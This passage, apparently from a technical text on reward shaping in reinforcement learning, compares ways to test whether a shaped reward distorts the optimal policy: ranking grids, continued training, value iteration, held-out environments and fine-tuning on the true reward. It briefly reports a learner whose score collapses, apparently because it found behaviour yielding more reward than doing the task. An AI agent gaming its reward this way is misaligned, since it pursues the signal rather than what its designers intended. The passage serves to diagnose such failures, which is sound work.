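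The rankings for learners 1 and 2 agree on three of the six pairs of rewards and disagree on the other three, so Kendall's τ is zero. A designer who looked only at learner 3 would reject F₃, although it is the only added reward here certain to preserve the optimal policy. A grid measures performance, so a designer cannot use it to distinguish a wrong optimum from slow learning.

The last column shows the results of continued training. F₁ falls from 0.90 to 0.30, which suggests that learner 1 eventually found a behavior that yields more reward than doing the task. To rule out general instability, the designer could take the agent at 0.90 and continue training one copy on R + F₁ and another on R alone. If only the first collapses, F₁ is responsible. F₂ stays at 0.75 while the true reward reaches 0.85, which could mean that its optimum is slightly wrong or that the learner is stuck. Even a curve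 that stays steady could fall with more training. At ten runs per cell, the last column takes more than three times as much training as the rest of the table.

Other tests can settle some of what the grid leaves open:

- *Solving a small model.* Value iteration on R + F, run to convergence, finds an optimal policy for the shaped reward, and the designer can then measure its true return. This is how Booth and colleagues found the rewards that made drinking forever optimal, and in the corridor it would find the threshold of 0.19 without training any agent. It is the only one of these tests that examines the optimum directly. It requires a model small enough to solve, with the same discount factor as in training, and its result may not carry over to the full environment. It reveals nothing about learning speed.
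- *Held-out environments.* The designer trains new agents from scratch in environments that the search did not use, with the true reward alone for comparison. Merely running the old policy there would mix up overfitting of the reward with overfitting of the policy. A pass covers only the differences that the new environments contain. Metoyer's searched reward passed on a new task and failed when a single action was added to an old one.
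- *Fine-tuning on the true reward.* The designer removes F at the end of the budget and continues training on R. If the true return rises quickly, F was probably holding the agent back. If it falls, the agent may still have needed F, as seems to have happened on Montezuma's Revenge when the bonus faded out. No change is ambiguous, because the policy may already be optimal or the learner may be stuck, like the greedy Q-learner in the corridor.
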